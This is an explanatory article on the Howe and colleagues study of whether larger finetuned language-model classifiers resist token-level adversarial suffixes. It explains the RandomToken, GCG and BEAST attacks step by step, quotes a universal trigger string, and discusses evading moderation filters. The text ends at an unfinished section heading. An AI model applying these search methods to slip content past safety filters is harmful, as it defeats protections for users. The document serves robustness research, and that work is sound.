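# How model size affects token-level adversarial attacks on finetuned text classifiers

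## What does it mean to attack a finetuned text classifier, and how is success measured?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many current classifiers are language models that have been finetuned, or trained further, on labelled examples. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input, often very small, that makes the classifier return the wrong label even though the correct label has not changed. Researchers first found such inputs for image classifiers, and later for speech recognisers, game-playing systems and language models.

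Language models gain abilities predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data, which raises the question of whether they also become harder to attack. In computer vision, larger networks and more pretraining data did improve robustness, though some researchers thought the gain was too slow to solve the problem. The evidence for language models was thin and mixed when Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers of ten different sizes in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. The final version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025), added a second model family, two more tasks and a third attack.

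### From an email to a label

One email in the study's data advertises term life insurance and begins "your family needs you three minutes". Its true label is spam. Before the email reaches the model, a template adds an instruction before it and the word "Answer:" after it. The instruction is to decide whether the email is spam and return SPAM or HAM (legitimate mail).

A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The models discussed here have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each with its own number. Spaces count as parts of tokens, so a word has one number at the start of a text and another after a space, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *GPT-NeoX*.

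The model turns each number into a vector, which is a list of 128 values in the study's smallest model and 5,120 in its largest. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information from the tokens so far. The values that control these steps are the model's parameters, and "model size" means the number of parameters. During pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token better. The last layer of a pretrained model therefore outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary.

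To build a classifier, Howe and colleagues replaced the model's last layer, which outputs 50,000 scores, with a classification head, a much smaller layer that outputs one score per label. The head takes as input the vector at the end of the text, the only position that carries information from the whole text. Its parameters start at random values, so its labels are useless until the model is finetuned. For each task, the researchers finetuned the model on 20,000 labelled examples for three epochs, or passes through the examples. When the insurance email then comes in, the head outputs two scores, and the classifier labels the email SPAM if that label's score is higher.

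### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies what an attacker may see and change. Gleave (2024), who co-wrote the study, explains in the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that the attacker may only append a certain number of tokens to the end of the text. In the study's version of the insurance email, the attacker leaves the original text unchanged and adds a short string after it, just before the word "Answer:". The string ends in fragments such as "McDonaldterms lenslier nel". The attack succeeds if the classifier then returns HAM.

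The attacker may add ten tokens in two of the study's three attacks and 25 in the third. The attacker searches for a new suffix for each email, so a suffix does not have to work on other emails. One attack requires access to the model's weights, while another tries random tokens and observes the output.

Counting the attacker's allowance in tokens works well within one family of models, because all sizes share a tokenizer and ten tokens give the attacker the same set of possible suffixes. It works less well between families. The second family in the study has a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens, about three times as many as the first, which gives an attacker about 60,000 times as many ten-token suffixes to choose from. A difference in attack success between the two families could therefore partly reflect their vocabulary sizes.

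The threat model also changed slightly between versions. In the 2024 version, the attacker could overwrite the password the user typed in one task, a password check. In the final version, the attacker leaves the password intact and adds tokens after it, as in the other tasks.

An attack is meaningful only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. If an attacker rewrote a glowing film review as a scathing one, the classifier would be right to switch from "positive" to "negative". Howe and colleagues assume that the true label survives the attack. In the program-generated tasks, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore everything after the password or the last word, so no suffix can change the correct answer. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a random sample by hand, though their note on the check doesn't give the sample size.

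The assumption that added tokens leave the correct label unchanged is easy to accept for spam and film reviews, since ten stray tokens do not turn an insurance advertisement into office mail. It is less secure for tasks where the classifier must choose the conversation in which an AI assistant behaves better, because the added tokens directly follow the second conversation. In one example from the study, a suffix containing the words "you're too moronic" follows the conversation originally labeled more harmless. A strict reader could take the insult as part of that conversation, which could change the correct label. Such cases are probably rare, since most suffixes are gibberish, but they would inflate the measured success of attacks on these tasks.

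### Attack success rate

The study's measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turns into errors:

attack success rate = (examples correct before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (examples correct before the attack)

Suppose a test set has 500 emails, the number the researchers used to evaluate adversarially trained models. If a classifier labels 480 correctly before the attack and the attack flips 120 of those to the wrong label, the attack success rate is 120 ÷ 480, or 25%. With 480 emails, random sampling alone gives this rate a standard error of about two percentage points.

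The calculation excludes the other 20 emails because the classifier got them wrong before the attack. Counting them as successes would credit the attack with the classifier's own mistakes.

A simpler measure would be plain accuracy under attack, the share of all 500 emails that the classifier still labels correctly. In the example it is 360 out of 500, or 72%. But a second classifier that labels only 360 emails correctly to begin with, and that no attack can move, also scores 72%. One of the two is capable and fragile, the other mediocre and immovable, and accuracy under attack cannot tell them apart. If the examples that were wrong at the start stay wrong, the relation is:

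accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Accuracy under attack is misleading in a study of model size because it depends partly on clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked text), which tends to rise with size. On film reviews, the smallest model in the 2024 version reached 87.5% clean accuracy and the largest 98%. If an attack had flipped exactly a quarter of each model's correct answers, accuracy under attack would have been about 66% for the small model and 74% for the large one. The large model would have appeared eight points more robust, even though the attack succeeded at the same rate on both.

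Attack success rate should be reported with clean accuracy, because a useless classifier that answers HAM to everything has an attack success rate of 0%: no suffix can change its answer. The rate leaves out examples the model already gets wrong, but this removes only part of the effect of the model's ability. A model that knows the answer to 40% of the questions in a balanced two-way task and guesses the rest scores about 70%. Three in seven of its correct answers are then lucky guesses, which a suffix can presumably overturn easily. On hard tasks, a high attack success rate may thus partly reflect how little the model knew.

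### The models

A fair test of size needs models that differ as little as possible in other ways. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of models built for this purpose at EleutherAI, an open research organisation. The suite originally had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained every model on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, in the same order and with the same batch size. It later added two smaller models, and Howe and colleagues used all ten.

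They count each model's parameters after replacing its last layer with the classification head, so their figures are lower than the models' names suggest. In the smallest model, this replaces 6.4 million parameters with 256. The table lists their counts next to the "non-embedding" counts from EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model card, which exclude the layers that convert between tokens and vectors.

| Pythia model | Parameters as a classifier | Non-embedding parameters |
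|---|---|---|
| 14M | 7.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 31M | 17.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 70M | 44.7 million | 18.9 million |
| 160M | 123.7 million | 85.1 million |
| 410M | 353.8 million | 302.3 million |
| 1B | 908.8 million | 805.7 million |
| 1.4B | 1.3 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 2.8B | 2.6 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 6.9B | 6.7 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 12B | 11.6 billion | 11.3 billion |

Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring model size by non-embedding parameters for most analyses. The choice of count matters mainly for the smallest models, because non-embedding parameters make up only 16% of the smallest classifier, compared with 98% of the largest. The largest classifier is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest by the counts that Howe and colleagues use, but about 9,500 times by non-embedding parameters. The models rank in the same order either way, but any estimate of how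 much robustness changes with each tenfold increase in size depends on which count is used.

The smallest classifier in the study was probably built on slightly different data from the rest, making it an exception to the shared recipe. Until February 2026, the address from which researchers downloaded the 14M model served a version that EleutherAI had trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That version now has its own page, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing duplicates, so the effect is likely small, but it affects the model at the very end of every trend line.

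Because all the models were trained on the same amount of text, the smaller ones had more training for their size. The 14M model was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on about 25. Pythia holds the data constant, which is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of parameter count, but it does not show what happens when a developer enlarges the model and its training data together. The Pile also contains emails from the energy company Enron, which is the source of the legitimate mail in the study's spam task. All ten models were probably pretrained on some of these messages.

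The study uses Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to check whether the Pythia results carry over to stronger and more recent models. Training data is less well controlled across sizes than in Pythia. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 18 trillion pretraining tokens and only outlines how the data was prepared, with earlier Qwen models filtering and sorting the text and generating some of it. The number of tokens used to train each size is not public. Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion for the 0.5B model and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones by scaling up the split in the previous generation, for which the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 12 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 7 trillion for the larger standard ones. If the estimate is right, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on more data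 than the larger ones, so comparing it with them does not isolate the effect of size.

### The tasks, and why classification

Each of the six tasks has two possible answers. Spam and IMDB (film reviews) are standard datasets of real text. Each example in Helpful and Harmless contains two conversations between a person and an AI assistant. For PasswordMatch and WordLength, the researchers wrote programs that generate the questions and their correct answers. They dropped texts of more than 1,000 tokens from every dataset so that the suffix would fit within the length the models can process.

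| Task | Question | Clean accuracy, 7.6 million parameters | Clean accuracy, 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.5% | 99% |
| IMDB | Is this review positive or negative? | 87.5% | 98% |
| PasswordMatch | Does the user's password match the system's? | 100% | 100% |
| WordLength | Is the second word longer than the first? | 83.6% | 97.6% |
| Helpful | In which conversation is the assistant more helpful? | below 75% | below 75% |
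| Harmless | In which conversation is the assistant more harmless? | below 75% | below 75% |

The exact figures for the first four tasks come from the 2024 version, in which the models trained for one epoch. In the final version, with three epochs, every model exceeds 85% on those four tasks, but no model reaches 75% on Helpful or Harmless.

These accuracies are the main reason classification suits a study of model size. A model with 7.6 million parameters cannot hold a conversation, so it would be pointless to test whether an attack makes it give dangerous advice. But it can sort email almost as well as a model 1,500 times larger. Attacks can therefore be tested on models of every size, and the models start from nearly the same accuracy on Spam and PasswordMatch, though not on Helpful and Harmless.

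Success is also easier to measure with a classifier than with a chatbot. As Gleave pointed out, with two labels researchers only need to check whether the classifier's answer was right before the attack and wrong after it. When they attack a chatbot, a person or an automated judge has to decide whether the reply was harmful, and judges disagree.

Many companies place a moderation filter in front of or behind a chatbot. This filter is a classifier, and an attacker must fool it to get a harmful request or reply through. Gleave presented the Harmless task as a model of this use. The task matches it only loosely, because it compares two conversations while a real filter judges one text at a time. Still, an attacker who adds a few tokens to get past a filter faces much the same problem as one who adds them to the insurance email.

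## How do the attacks work, and what makes one stronger?

An attacker who can add ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possible suffixes, far too many to test. Every token-level attack is therefore a search that proposes some suffixes, runs the classifier on them, and repeats until the label flips or it reaches a set limit. Howe and colleagues used three attacks, RandomToken, GCG and BEAST, which differ mainly in how they choose the suffixes to test.

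### RandomToken

In each iteration, RandomToken draws ten tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, adds them to the end of the email and runs the classifier. If the label is now wrong, the attack stops. Otherwise it discards the ten tokens and draws ten new ones. This attack produced the "McDonaldterms lenslier nel" suffix on the insurance email.

Nothing carries over from one iteration to the next, so the last draw is no more likely to succeed than the first. If a share q of all possible suffixes flips the label of a given email, the chance of success within T iterations is:

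chance of success = 1 − (1 − q)^T

Howe and colleagues allowed RandomToken 1,280 iterations. With that many, the attack succeeds 72% of the time if one suffix in 1,000 flips an email's label, but only about 1% of the time if one in 100,000 does. Its success rate therefore depends on how common harmful suffixes are, and a classifier can do well against it if they exist but are rare.

### GCG

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, can find rare suffixes because it improves one suffix step by step. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed it to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. It needs a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. For a chatbot, the loss measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". A classifier writes no reply,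 so Howe and colleagues used the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and the label the attacker wants:

loss = −ln(probability of the target label)

The target label for the insurance email is HAM. If the classifier gives HAM a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. With only two labels, the classifier's answer changes to HAM once that probability passes 50%, which is when the loss drops below 0.69. RandomToken counts a suffix that raises the probability from 10% to 40% as a failure, but GCG keeps it and makes further changes to it.

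GCG starts from an arbitrary ten-token suffix. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix tokens.
2. At each of the ten positions, use the gradient to shortlist the 256 tokens that look most likely to lower the loss.
3. Make 128 candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one token changed, at a random position, to a random token from that position's shortlist.
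4. Run the classifier on all 128 candidates and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The gradient step comes from an earlier attack on text classifiers, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) describe in *HotFlip*. A model receives each token as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 everywhere else. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if any of these entries rose slightly. If g(a) and g(b) are the gradient's values for tokens a and b at some position, then:

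estimated change in loss from replacing a with b = g(b) − g(a)

One forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (working back through its layers to get the gradient) give this estimate for every possible swap. A ten-token suffix has about 500,000 single-token swaps, and computing the exact loss for each would take a separate forward pass.

The estimate is reliable only for very small changes, and a token swap is never small, because it changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The loss can curve sharply between those two points. *White-to-Black* (2019) adds forward-pass tests to HotFlip because the estimate is "not guaranteed to be correct", which makes the search slower.

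### One GCG step worked through

Suppose the suffix has only three tokens, "lamp river seven", and the classifier gives HAM a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. To keep the example small, the shortlist has two tokens per position instead of 256, and GCG tests four candidates instead of 128. The example's numbers are invented.

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Loss when tested | Probability of HAM |
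|---|---|---|---|
| lamp → meeting | 0.40 | 2.53 | 8% |
| lamp → gas | 1.50 | not tested | |
| river → schedule | 1.10 | 0.92 | 40% |
| river → Monday | 1.60 | 1.90 | 15% |
| seven → attached | 1.30 | 1.20 | 30% |
| seven → forward | 1.80 | not tested | |

An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose "meeting". Its estimated loss of 0.40 is below 0.69, so the swap should flip the label, but it actually makes the classifier slightly more confident that the email is spam. Testing reveals this error, so GCG keeps "lamp schedule seven" instead. HAM is still the less likely label at 40%, so the search continues.

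GCG changes one token per iteration and then computes a new gradient for the new suffix. "Attached" also lowered the loss, but GCG doesn't make both swaps at once because the two words might work in the same way. If they do, the second would add little once the first is in place.

The two untested swaps might have been better still. At full size, the shortlists hold 2,560 swaps and GCG tests at most 128 of them, or 5%. Two runs on the same email can therefore end with different suffixes. The loss can also rise between iterations, because the published algorithm picks the best of the new candidates without comparing it with the current suffix.

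The choice of which positions to change can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, uses the same gradient as GCG but picks a single position before each iteration and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of candidates per iteration, trying to make the chatbot Vicuna produce exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%.

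The suffixes GCG finds are mostly gibberish, but not always random. One suffix for a legitimate email about a failed schedule download includes "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "pharmacological", words more typical of spam.

### BEAST

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, or Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack, a gradient-free attack designed to be fast and produce readable text. BEAST builds the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, and keeps a set of several unfinished suffixes, called the beam.

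Howe and colleagues run BEAST with a beam size of seven. The algorithm first draws seven different tokens to serve as one-token suffixes. It then draws seven possible next tokens for each suffix, which gives 49 two-token suffixes. (This assumes that the number of next tokens equals the beam size, as in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments.) It runs the classifier on all 49, keeps the seven with the lowest loss, and extends those in the same way until the suffixes are 25 tokens long. It also saves the best suffix of any length found so far, so unlike GCG, it never ends with a worse result than an earlier one.

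In the original attack, the next tokens come from the target model's own predictions. This keeps the suffix readable, which helps it get past filters that reject gibberish. *ADAPT* (2026) points out that it also saves computation, because one forward pass both scores a candidate and supplies the predictions for the next token.

A classifier can't supply such predictions, because its classification head has replaced the layer that made them. Howe and colleagues therefore drew the tokens from a small base model (pretrained but not finetuned). They used the 14M model for attacks on Pythia and the smallest Qwen2.5 model for attacks on Qwen2.5. The small model proposes tokens that would plausibly come next in the text, whether or not they would mislead the classifier. The classifier's scores affect only which proposals are kept. This probably makes the attack less efficient, but it makes model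 sizes easier to compare, because the proposals for every target in each family come from the same model.

Howe and colleagues ran BEAST with a shorter suffix and a narrower beam than Sadasivan and colleagues had used against chatbots, and they describe this version as weaker but faster. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well BEAST works at full strength.

### What makes an attack stronger

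The table shows the settings for attacks on classifiers that have had no training against attacks.

| | RandomToken | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens added | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Iterations | 1,280 | 2 or 10, depending on the task | 25 |
| Suffixes tested per iteration | 1 | 128 | 49 |
| Source of new tokens | the whole vocabulary, at random | gradient shortlists | a small base model |
| Kept for the next iteration | nothing | one suffix | seven suffixes |
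| Needed from the classifier | its label | its weights | its score for each label |

Researchers usually vary the number of iterations, but an iteration means something different in each attack. RandomToken tests one suffix per iteration, while GCG tests 128 and also computes a gradient, though the tests take up nearly all of the compute. Ten iterations of GCG therefore test 1,280 suffixes, the same number as a full run of RandomToken, and BEAST tests about 1,200. When GCG runs for ten iterations, any difference in success between it and RandomToken, the other ten-token attack, comes from how they choose suffixes. When GCG runs for only two, it tests 256 suffixes and leaves at least eight of the ten tokens in the arbitrary starting suffix unchanged.

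Testing more candidates per iteration makes GCG more likely to find the best swap on its shortlists. In BEAST, the number of candidates depends on the beam width. Doubling both the beam size and the number of next tokens quadruples the tests in each iteration. Sadasivan and colleagues varied the beam width in attacks on a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, and the success rate rose from 66% at ten seconds per prompt to 98% at 2.65 minutes.

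Lengthening the suffix can by itself make an attack much stronger. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, attacked a sentiment classifier that labelled 86% of positive film reviews correctly. Adding one word to the front of each review cut this to 46%, three words to 29%, and ten words to 13%.

Each BEAST iteration adds a token to the suffix, so running more iterations increases both the search effort and the amount of text the attacker can add. If success rises between 10 and 25 iterations, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the longer search and how much from the longer suffix. GCG's suffix stays at ten tokens however many iterations it runs, so a plot of its success against iterations shows the effect of a longer search alone. To measure that effect in BEAST, a researcher would need to fix the suffix length and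 vary the beam width.

The position of the attack tokens affects both what the attacker can do and how much compute the attack takes. Besides the usual suffix, Howe and colleagues tried inserting the ten tokens 90% of the way through the text, and at the front. A model processes text from left to right, so when only the suffix changes, it can reuse its computation for everything before it. When the tokens are at the front, the model has to reprocess the whole text for every candidate attack. This took so much compute that the researchers ran the front position with only one random seed.

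An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. In experiments on a news classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that an attacker with the gradient did far more damage than one who queried the classifier with random character changes. GCG uses the gradient, so it requires a copy of the model, while RandomToken can be run by anyone who can send emails through a spam filter and see the result.

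The last setting is whether the attacker searches for a new suffix for each email, as in the study by Howe and colleagues, or one suffix for all of them. Zou and colleagues also give a universal version of GCG, which sums the gradients from several prompts and adds another prompt each time the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues found universal triggers, including "zoning tapping fiennes", which made the model classify most of the positive reviews as negative. Once someone has found such a string, others can use it without access to the model.

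A universal suffix is harder to find because the same string has to work on every email. An attacker who searches separately for each email could also choose that string, so the best tailored suffixes do at least as well as the best universal suffix of the same length. Success rates for universal suffixes therefore tend to understate how vulnerable a classifier is to an attacker who tailors the suffix to each email.

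Wallace and colleagues also banned words that express sentiment, to stop the search from adding "amazing" to a negative review. GCG's published algorithm has no such rule, so some of its successes on film reviews may come from words that a human reader would also count as praise or criticism.

### Why word-substitution attacks are not comparable

Many earlier attacks on text classifiers change words in the original text instead of adding tokens to it. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which first deletes each word in turn to find the ones the classifier relies on most. It then tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each word, starting with the most important. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word and keep the sentence close enough in meaning, as measured by a separate model. The attack stops when the label flips or it has gone through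 all the words.

BERT-Attack works similarly, but uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested both attacks on film reviews, averaging 215 words, against BERT, an early language model finetuned as a classifier.

| | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 13.6% | 11.4% |
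| Share of words changed | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Similarity to the original (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Queries per review | 1,134 | 454 |

If the reviews that BERT misclassified before the attacks stay misclassified, these figures correspond to attack success rates of about 85% and 87%. The attacks changed roughly 13 and 9 words per review, close to the ten tokens that GCG adds. These rates are not directly comparable to GCG's because they measure something different.

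GCG can add any string but can't change the original text, while TextFooler can replace words in the original, but only with near-synonyms. A classifier could therefore resist one attack and fail against the other. A budget of ten tokens is the same for any email, whereas a budget set as a share of words grows with the text. In Jin and colleagues' tests on BERT, TextFooler changed about three words in the average 20-word film review and about 100 in the average 885-word news article.

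When TextFooler fails, it has often run out of permitted synonyms, so running it for longer would not help. GCG never runs out of swaps to try, so whether it fails on an email depends much more on when the attacker chose to stop.

The success of word-substitution attacks depends heavily on how similar the altered text must be to the original. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of the text. The average rating was 3.28 out of 5, below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable. When the researchers tightened the similarity limits and added a grammar checker, without changing the search, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Reports of the original limit differ. Jin and colleagues give the minimum similarity between swapped words as 0.7, while Morris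 and colleagues give it as 0.5.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found a similar contrast. Their HotFlip attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of news articles when it could change up to 10% of the characters. When they adapted it to swap whole words under strict similarity rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 2% of film reviews. The classifiers and datasets also differed, but the similarity rules probably explain much of the gap.

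Loose limits can also make a poor search look like a good one. Published success rates had suggested that TextFooler searched better than an older genetic algorithm, but the genetic algorithm did better when Morris and colleagues gave both the same limits. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends separating the search algorithm, the set of changes it may make and the number of queries it may use. If a new attack alters more than one of these, a higher success rate doesn't show which caused the improvement.

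This advice also applies to comparisons between GCG and BEAST. BEAST adds 25 tokens and GCG adds only ten, but GCG can choose from the whole vocabulary, while BEAST draws its tokens from the predictions of a small language model. If GCG succeeds more often on the same classifier, the reason could be its use of the gradient, its wider choice of tokens, or both. Comparing model sizes within one family avoids this problem if the attack and its settings stay the same.

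## Why do results differ between tasks and between training runs?

Larger Pythia classifiers resisted GCG much better than small ones on film reviews, but no better on WordLength. On Spam, the classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than the one with 123.7 million. Some of this variation may come from the tasks and some from chance, because random choices in training make two runs of the same recipe produce different models. Howe and colleagues ran an experiment on chance but none on what makes the tasks differ, and they leave the effect of task complexity to future work. Explanations of the task differences therefore rest on conjecture or on comparing the published results.

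### What sets the tasks apart

The table lists features of each task that could affect the results. Howe and colleagues chose the number of GCG iterations for each task so that success rates would not cluster near 0% or 100%. The last column is therefore a rough guide to how easy each task's classifiers are to attack.

| Task | Text that varies | Lowest clean accuracy, smallest and largest Pythia | Prompt says to ignore trailing text | GCG iterations |
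|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | an email | 98.0%, 99.0% | no | 10 |
| IMDB | a film review | 86.1%, 95.5% | no | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | two passwords | 99.5%, 99.5% | yes | 10 |
| WordLength | two words | 87.6%, 96.0% | yes | 2 |
| Helpful | two conversations | 60.9%, 60.9% | no | 2 |
| Harmless | two conversations | 59.4%, 68.8% | no | 2 |

One explanation is that classifiers have smaller margins on harder tasks. The margin is the gap between a classifier's scores for the two labels, which equals ln(p/(1 − p)) if it gives the label it chooses probability p. If the classifier rates an email 99% likely to be spam, an attack has to close a gap of 4.6, compared with only 0.2 if it rates the email 55% likely. Many of the correct answers on Helpful and Harmless are probably lucky guesses, which would have small margins.

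Thin margins are consistent with the results on the two conversation tasks, but clean accuracy cannot explain the WordLength results. The WordLength and IMDB classifiers are about equally accurate at both ends of the size range, yet two attack iterations were enough for WordLength, and size helped only on IMDB. Howe and colleagues report accuracies but not margins, and accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for margin because a model can be right by a little or by a lot. The margin explanation is untested, but it could be tested easily by grouping examples by their margin before the attack. If margins fully explain the differences, examples with equal margins should break equally often on every task.

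Task difficulty also does not predict which tasks larger models are more robust on. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust than smaller ones on Harmless, the hard task, but not on Spam, the easy one.

One might also expect larger models to resist suffixes better on PasswordMatch and WordLength, because they may follow the instruction to ignore trailing text more closely. However, finetuning doesn't teach the classifier to follow it. The instruction appears in all 20,000 training examples, and clean examples contain no stray text to ignore, so following it never improves the model's predictions. Any tendency to follow it would have to come from pretraining. The instruction also can't explain why Howe and colleagues used ten GCG iterations on PasswordMatch and only two on WordLength, since both prompts contain it. Repeating the finetuning and the attacks with the instruction removed from both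 prompts would show whether it affects robustness at any size, but Howe and colleagues report no such comparison.

In PasswordMatch, the attacker could overwrite the user's password in the 2024 version of the study but not in the final version. Suppose the system password is "spinodal" and the user typed "distraught". In the 2024 version, the attacker could in principle replace "distraught" with "spinodal", which would make GRANTED the correct answer. In the final version, the passwords still differ after the attack, so the attacker has to make the classifier answer GRANTED incorrectly. Success rates from the two versions therefore measure different things, and a change between them isn't evidence about the models.

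The ten-token suffix also makes up a much larger share of some inputs than of others. A WordLength prompt has about 50 words of fixed instructions plus the two words to compare, so the suffix is roughly an eighth of the input and several times as long as the two words. In a 215-word film review, the average length in Li and colleagues' tests, it is about 3%. WordLength fits the expectation that short inputs break first, but PasswordMatch is just as short and took ten iterations, while the much longer conversation tasks took two. Share is therefore not decisive, though it could still matter alongside other causes. A researcher could isolate its effect by padding the two-word prompts with neutral text and attacking them again.

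Another feature does match the last column of the table. WordLength, Helpful and Harmless all ask which of two items ranks higher, with the answers FIRST and SECOND, and the suffix comes right after the second item. The classifier may treat the extra tokens as part of that item, which would make the second word look longer or the second reply look worse. This inference deserves little weight because it rests on only six tasks. A random split of the tasks into two groups of three would match the column one time in ten, and there are many features to try.

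The direction in which an attack flips the label may also matter. Howe and colleagues report one success rate per task, which pools attacks that turn spam into legitimate mail with attacks that do the reverse. If attacks flip 90% of legitimate emails and 10% of spam, the pooled rate on a balanced set is 50%, the same as if they flipped half of each. The difference would be large for a company running a spam filter, because spammers only need spam to be classified as legitimate.

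Attacks should succeed more often on some true labels than on others. Extra text after a matching password makes it look like a mismatch, so GRANTED should be easier to turn into DENIED than the reverse. On WordLength, FIRST should likewise be easier to turn into SECOND. Counting successes separately for each true label would test this without new attacks.

### Qwen2.5 and its synthetic data

In the Qwen2.5 family, model size did not affect robustness on the Spam task. Howe and colleagues write that larger models generated much of the family's pretraining text, and they conjecture that learning from this text may have given the small models comparable robustness on simple tasks such as Spam, but not on harder ones such as Harmless.

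Alibaba has not released Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so outsiders cannot check how much of it resembles either task. The conjecture may also be unnecessary, since the flat result may have a simpler explanation that is not specific to Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 models cover only the upper part of the Pythia size range, where Pythia shows no steady improvement on Spam either, and Pythia's training data, the Pile, predates the practice of filling pretraining data with model-written text. The smallest Qwen2.5 model may also have had more pretraining data than the others, which would work against any benefit from size.

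To test the conjecture, a developer would have to pretrain models of several sizes, once with the synthetic text and once without it. If the conjecture is right, the synthetic text should improve robustness on Spam more for the small models than for the large ones.

### How much depends on the training run

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the classification head. Repeating the finetuning with different seeds shows how much those choices affect the results. Pretraining also involves random choices, but EleutherAI pretrained each size in the original Pythia suite only once, and repeating the pretraining would have been expensive.

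*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a post published alongside the first version of the study, describes finetuning and attacking each of several checkpoints from near the end of pretraining. The researchers did this on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch, for models of up to about one billion parameters. The checkpoints came from the last 3% of pretraining according to the post, but from the last 10% according to the paper. EleutherAI saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps out of 143,000, so the first window contains five checkpoints and the second fifteen.

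Attack success rates varied widely between models of the same size. In the 2024 paper, Howe and colleagues report that changing the checkpoint or the seed of the classification head affected the success rate as much as a tenfold change in model size, or more. The checkpoint mattered more than the seed. The post makes the slightly weaker claim that chance had a larger effect than a twofold change in size, and sometimes a larger effect than a tenfold change. The paper states the result in words and the post shows it as a scatterplot, so there is no published standard deviation to use in later calculations.

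The checkpoint effect is surprisingly large. Two checkpoints from late in pretraining share the same initial weights and nearly all of their training, so they should be much more alike than two models pretrained separately. If robustness varies this much within one run, it probably varies at least as much between runs.

Howe and colleagues suggest that finetuning can reach many solutions that classify clean text about equally well, but only some of these also resist attack. The solution a run reaches would then depend largely on luck and little on model size. They did not test this idea, but it fits how they trained the models, because training on clean text does not penalise a classifier for reacting badly to ten stray tokens.

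The smaller models varied less from checkpoint to checkpoint. The researchers think this is only because the attack succeeded on nearly every example, which left little room for differences. If so, the checkpoints of small models differ more than the measured noise suggests.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, have since supplied the repeated pretraining runs that were missing. They trained nine more models at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M, changing both the starting parameters and the way documents were shuffled into batches. With the originals, this gives ten runs per size. The nine new 14M models also used the standard Pile, which avoids the data mismatch in the original 14M model.

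Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across runs of the same size, but the individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is for models guessing evenly among four options, two runs with a kappa of 0.5 give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Runs with equal accuracy can therefore differ on many individual questions. Spam classifiers that are 98% accurate can disagree on only a few clean emails, but they could still disagree on attacked ones.

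Two of the 50 runs, both at 410M, were outliers in accuracy and had sudden loss spikes during pretraining. Researchers who test one pretrained model per size could happen to include such a run and mistake its weaknesses for an effect of size.

### What 500 examples and three seeds can resolve

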